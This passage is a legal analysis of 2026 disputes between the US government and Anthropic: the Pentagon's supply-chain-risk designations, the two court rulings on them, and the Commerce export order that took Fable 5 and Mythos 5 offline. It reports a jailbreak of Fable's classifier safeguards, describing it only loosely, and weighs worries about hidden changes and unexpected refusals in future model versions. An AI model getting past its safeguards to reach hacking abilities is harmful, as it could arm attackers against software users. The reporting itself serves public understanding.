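The First Amendment adds a separate limit. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some recipients feared this would alienate the people they were trying to help. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition 6–2. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may decide what activities it pays for, but may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". He admitted that the line is often unclear, because the government can describe almost any condition as part of the program.

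GSA's March draft required a contractor to make commercial efforts to ensure that its AI system "is developed and monitored" according to the two principles, one of which is ideological neutrality. The courts have not decided whether a developer's choices about how its model answers political questions are protected speech, but assume that they are. Suppose the developer sells the same model to an agency and to 50 million private users, and an official complains that its answers about affirmative action are slanted.

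If the agency accepts a separate set of instructions for its own version of the model, the condition would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because the agency is choosing the answers it pays for and the developer can still offer the public whatever it likes. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court similarly let the government forbid abortion counselling within a federally funded family planning project because clinics could still provide it elsewhere with their own money.

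The result could change if the official insists on the word "developed" and demands different training. Training a separate government model may cost too much for a contract of this size. If so, the developer would have to retrain the model it sells to everyone or lose the sale. Retraining would change its speech to 50 million private users because of a federal purchase, which is close to what the Court rejected in 2013. The government could reply that the developer, unlike the HIV groups, does not have to profess any belief. It could add that the 2013 case concerned grants, and that courts often give the government more freedom when it buys something for its own use. These are serious arguments, but they are weaker if the official objects to a viewpoint in the model's answers and cannot show that those answers are false.

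The final clause still refers to how a contractor will "design, train, and configure" its model, but calls for accuracy and objectivity instead of ideological neutrality. Customers ordinarily want accuracy. The government's new right to suspend a model at any time may be the larger risk, because an official who dislikes a developer's politics could use it without accusing the model of bias. Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996) arose after a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish collector who had criticised the county. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. A developer could bring the same claim, but would have to prove why the agency stopped using its model.

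## Anthropic's court fight over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, Hegseth could have ended its contract and bought a model from another company. He went further and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He issued two designations at once, each under a different statute. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other.

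### From the negotiations to the ban

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic dropped most of them and kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

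Dario Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two episodes from this period later became part of the case against Anthropic. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits authorised. Michael took this as a claim to an approval role in military operations. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media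 reports in the court record that linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February, giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

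At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. But the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that time, Trump wrote, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

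A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from letting its marketing staff use Claude, and a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from selling Claude to hospitals.

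Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off Claude within days, before the Pentagon had done its paperwork. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risks on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, told its clients that the designations covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

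More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It sued in two courts on 9 March.

### The two designation statutes

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws with different routes to court. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign-made components would expose military networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which extended similar powers to agencies across the government.

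| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Procedure | Consultation with procurement officials; a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; an explanation to Congress | A similar written finding and notice to Congress, plus advance notice to the supplier and 30 days to respond; the agency can postpone the supplier's notice if national security is urgently at stake |
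| Reach | Military purchases for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that an agency buys directly or through contractors, including for ordinary systems |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, if the supplier files within 60 days |

Section 3252 also bars court review when the government limits what it discloses about a designation. Lawfare argued in March that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. The government eventually filed its whole administrative record on the public docket.

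The first rulings in the two cases differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* noted that the section 4713 designation remained in effect. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

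### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin issued her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She began with the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If the company shows all three, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that it could have.

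The government argued that a company's position in a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin answered that the proper limits on military use of AI are a matter of great public concern, and that Anthropic's speech about them was protected even though it concerned a contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

The parties mostly disagreed about motive. Lin relied on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". One of the reasons Michael's memorandum gave for calling the company an unacceptable threat was that it had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ban came one day after Amodei's public refusal, although the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years without complaint.

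The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because two days before Amodei's statement he had threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the contract term. Lin rejected the argument partly because the government also said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. That inference is open to question, since a department could reasonably worry less about a supplier that had accepted its terms.

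Lin's reasoning about the scope of the measures was stronger. A dispute over a contract term might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

The government also argued that the speech claim should be judged by the more lenient test courts use when it acts as an employer or customer rather than when it governs. Under that test, courts weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations, as they did for the Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised his county. Lin held that the test did not apply here, because a customer cannot order thousands of private companies to boycott a supplier, and added that the government would lose even if it did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending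 a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

### Due process and the contractor boycott

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away a legal right. This protection applies when the government stigmatizes a company and also takes away a legal benefit, but an official's insult alone does not trigger it. The government had branded Anthropic a danger to the country, and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work.

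Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided a similar case about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". The judges held that, unless it had a particular need for haste, the Pentagon had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let Hesai answer it first. Lin saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently.

The Pentagon's assessment might have changed if it had discussed the risk with Anthropic earlier. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic then gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model running on Pentagon systems. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it. The government stopped relying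 on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

Lin next struck down the order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which she called a secondary boycott. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order and asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. She pointed out that he had never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it unannounced by denying future contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic.

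### Why Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had reasoned that Anthropic's limits met this definition because they would give it a veto over operations. Lin disagreed, because the law covers covert acts such as inserting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. The government argued as a fallback that a company so hostile might turn to sabotage later. Lin found nothing to support that prediction, and she thought a supplier does not become a potential enemy by asking questions or insisting on its terms. Otherwise the secretary could apply the label to any company he found hard to trust.

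The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His letters to Congress left out the explanation the statute requires. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote this one while negotiating the contract. He explained that his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

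Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael had produced his analysis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and two days later he was close to a deal with the company he had just described as hostile.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no authority, from Congress or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its products. The claim matters for presidential power more broadly, and the steel companies won with the same argument in 1952. Lin replied that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She barred agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and came without due process, but did not hold that a president lacks the power to tell agencies what to stop buying.

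Her ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon can end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier, as long as it does so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's main passages.

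Katsas's argument depends on the differences between the two statutes. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and will not do. In his view, if that training leads Claude to refuse a lawful Pentagon task, Anthropic has denied the Pentagon part of the product's function. Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

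Anthropic objected that it had no back door or remote switch. Its two limits were also purely contractual. The majority answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour in each version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The risk therefore lay more in the next version of Claude than in the one the Pentagon already had.

The text supports this reading. Congress already had the 2010 definition when it wrote the 2018 law, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But in ordinary English, "manipulate" often implies trickery, and without that implication it covers a very wide range of conduct. For example, a drone manufacturer that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports has also designed a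 product that sometimes does not follow its owner's instructions.

The majority briefly addressed the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. It held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by each contractor.

### Notice and retaliation in the D.C. Circuit

The 2018 law normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but Hegseth cited urgency to postpone this step. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the underlying determination until 19 March. The majority found any error harmless, reasoning that an earlier challenge would have made no difference because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge". Anthropic had later responded to the evidence, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June.

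This reasoning assumes that Hegseth was as open to persuasion in June as he would have been before the designation. His February post had ended, "This decision is final." Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, because she could not presume that an earlier response would have made no difference.

The majority also held that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic its hearing afterwards, which would distinguish the case from Hesai's. An active military conflict makes urgency more plausible, but the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. It could answer that it urgently needed to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems, even if removing it from existing ones would be slow.

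On retaliation, the D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but disagreed about why the Pentagon designated the company. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI.

The sequence of events fits this explanation, since Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without losing its clearance. But the majority's contrast leaves out a third possibility, that officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon during the negotiations. Michael's memorandum is the most direct evidence for this, because it lists the company's conduct in the press as increasing the risk.

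### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that "manipulate" means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson also wrote that the company replacing Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". The Pentagon could then use a law about sabotage to win contract negotiations.

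The majority could reply that the secretary must still identify a risk, put his findings in writing and defend them in court. The value of those safeguards depends on how closely judges examine the findings. If judges treat any restriction on a product as manipulation, and accept a "clean break" as enough to show that milder measures would not work, a secretary would usually meet the standard easily.

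### The Pentagon's dependence on a supplier

The government's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will work. This argument does not assume that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified systems. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

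The military has always depended on suppliers but can usually inspect what they deliver. An engineer can take an engine apart to find out why it stalls, but nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. Testers find the refusals they think to look for, and one they missed might first appear during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and that Katsas worried it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

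The Pentagon also needs new versions, because an old model soon falls behind those its opponents may be using. With every new version, it has to trust the developer's choices again. Anthropic had said that giving up its two limits would contradict its deeply held values. An official could reasonably wonder what the company would do if it suspected the Pentagon of ignoring those limits. Even without planting anything harmful, it might sincerely decide that its next model should be more cautious about weapons, and consider this ordinary safety work.

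Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed this dependence, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. The Pentagon said it needed a designation to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to offer ways to address it. A designation is still faster and more complete than renegotiating with each contractor.

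The argument that the military should answer to voters, not to a supplier, also applies here. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier that makes itself critical to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses of its product. Soldiers bear the consequences if the company is wrong about a particular use.

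Much of this applies to every AI developer. Lin observed that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI has more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. The government can answer that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in principle, and that a supplier's willingness to agree is some evidence of how it will behave later.

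The Pentagon's conduct is mixed evidence. It kept using Claude during the transition, which might mean it did not really fear the model or still needed it. The government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's later model, is harder to explain. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

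The argument from dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop relying on Anthropic, a weaker reason to call the company a security threat, and no reason for a boycott by contractors. Anthropic's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws, and neither has authority over the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition of risk. It held only that her ruling did not control its review under the 2018 law, a review Congress had assigned to it alone.

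The two rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, because both designations followed from the same events and Michael's memorandum. However, Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which contained the most hostile language and went furthest beyond the contract dispute. A government can have a lawful reason for one measure and an unlawful motive for a broader one taken the same week. This explains most of the difference between the rulings, but not all of it, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation.

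The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and other agencies cannot use Trump's post as grounds for cutting Anthropic off.

A company might sell the Pentagon translation software but forbid its use in interrogations. Under either ruling, the company can refuse to sell at all, and it can publicly oppose the Pentagon's interrogation policy. Lin's reasoning would also protect it if it openly insisted on the restriction, since the Pentagon could then buy from someone else but could not treat the company as a saboteur.

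The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law gives the company much less protection. If the company trains its software to reject interrogation transcripts, it has manipulated the product to deny a function. Even a written restriction that the software doesn't enforce could count against the company, because the Pentagon might fear that the next version will enforce it. The company would have to argue that translation matters less to military operations than Claude did, or prove that officials were really punishing its speech. It could avoid the problem by never selling to the military, but then it could not negotiate limits on how the military uses its software.

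The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. According to Law360's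 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant this one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the disagreement between the judges and the importance of the statute also make a rehearing more likely. Granting one would ordinarily cancel the September judgment, but it would not by itself lift the designation, because the court refused to suspend it in April. If the court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

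In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED expected that litigation over the two rulings could last for years.

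## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department forced it to take its two newest models offline within hours. Commerce used export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreigners. These rules apply to a developer whether or not it sells to the government, and breaking them can be a crime.

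### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had studied for decades, and combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

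On 9 June Anthropic released two products that share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Much of Fable's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. But a user who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have much the same hacking tool as the Glasswing partners.

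Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, so the events of the following week were probably not the only reason for the order.

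### The jailbreak and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable after its release, found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

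Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

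Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and a name or a payment card does not establish citizenship. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Dario Amodei called Lutnick after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is correct, Commerce used a law about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans as well.

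### Conflicting accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, gave the administration's account the next day, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

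Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

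Both sides say that on Friday officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down and the company argued that the finding was harmless. An official could reasonably call that a refusal, and Anthropic could reasonably say that nobody had told it what to repair, so their accounts of the conversations conflict less than they first appear to. The two sides also disagree about the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and distributed Fable anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company had earlier claimed only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object.

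Most outside experts who commented on the jailbreak agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders normally ask. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

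The administration was worried about more than this one technique. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results, because jailbreaking GPT-5.5 does not give anyone Mythos's abilities. If testers had found one gap within two days, a hostile intelligence service might find a wider one. Anthropic had also described the underlying abilities as too dangerous for the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had supplied the government's justification by describing its product as a weapon.

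Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests for deciding when to restrict a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do more than it already could with other tools. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, whatever other tools can do. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. Hoefer thinks the second is also defensible, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, but warns that it could cover nearly every frontier model. Even under the second test, the government needed evidence that a jailbreak could reach Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had reached them this way, which Anthropic denies. Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity.

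### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce restrict exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, its export control agency, does this in two main ways. It keeps a list of sensitive items and the countries for which each needs a licence. It also has rules against particular uses, such as building missiles, which can apply to items that are not on the list. An exporter may not know that a customer plans such a use, so BIS can tell it by sending an "is informed" letter. The process works as follows:

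1. BIS decides that a company's exports carry an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use.
2. It writes to the company, usually in private. It does not have to publish a proposal or take public comments.
3. From then on, the company needs a licence for every transaction the letter covers. It applies through an online portal, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application.
4. If the company goes ahead without a licence, it faces civil penalties. A person who breaks the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.
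5. The requirement lasts until BIS changes or withdraws it.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A chipmaker that receives one usually loses some customers in one country, whereas Anthropic lost all its users of two products.

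The deemed-export rule extends these controls to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Under this rule, a company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco has exported them to Canada if the engineer is on a work visa, but not if the engineer has a green card.

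### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use", or of an item reaching a military-intelligence agency. It applies to specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce used this provision to restrict every foreign national, and notes that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models would enable. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Trump refused even the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

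Commerce could argue that the worldwide scope is justified because the provision also covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer would probably not sign up for Fable from Beijing, and could use a front company in Portugal instead. If Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities give the risk finding some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The diversion argument also has gaps, because the same officer could recruit an American, whom the letter left free to use the model. And Anthropic knows who its own foreign employees are, so the difficulty of identifying users does not justify restricting those employees.

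The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, which describes a frontier model better than the first provision does. It lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control, and this supports Lutnick's use of a letter. But Congress intended these controls for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licences. That is true of these letters generally, but it does not show that Commerce had met the separate requirements of section 4817.

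### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce's powers under both provisions cover exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Even a well-founded fear of hacking would therefore not be enough to support the order unless Anthropic was exporting something when Fable answered a foreigner's question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things Commerce might treat as the export: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and access to the running model.

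The weights are the easiest case for Commerce, because a foreign government with a copy could run the model on its own computers and remove the safeguards. The Biden administration tried to control such transfers in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as Biden's reporting duty, and exempted models whose weights were public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describe it as unenforced. Either way, Commerce was not enforcing any published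 control on weights when Anthropic released Fable.

A control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, but not ordinary users, who have only API access. Rozenshtein points out that the control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic could dispute even this part of the order. The export rules distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run and people can barely understand. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. A model's weights resemble object code in that a computer can run them but nobody can read them. But Commerce would probably win this point, because the Diffusion Rule had classified weights as technology and, according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights probably does release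 technology.

The second possibility is that a dangerous answer is itself an export. A user in Lisbon might ask Fable to examine a hospital's database software and receive working attack code, which would clearly have crossed a border. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using certain items. Since 2021 they have controlled some technology for developing intrusion software, with an exemption for sharing information to disclose or repair vulnerabilities. The attack code might therefore need a licence, while advice on fixing the vulnerability probably would not, and a summary of a novel certainly would not.

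This theory fits what officials said they feared, but not the letter. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, and Harvard Law Review notes that he did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. A control on attack code would also justify making Anthropic filter out attack code, but not blocking foreigners from harmless uses such as asking about novels. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that it could not trust the filters. It could argue that even one successful attack on a hospital would be too many. Anthropic answers that every developer's safeguards fail in some narrow cases, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases.

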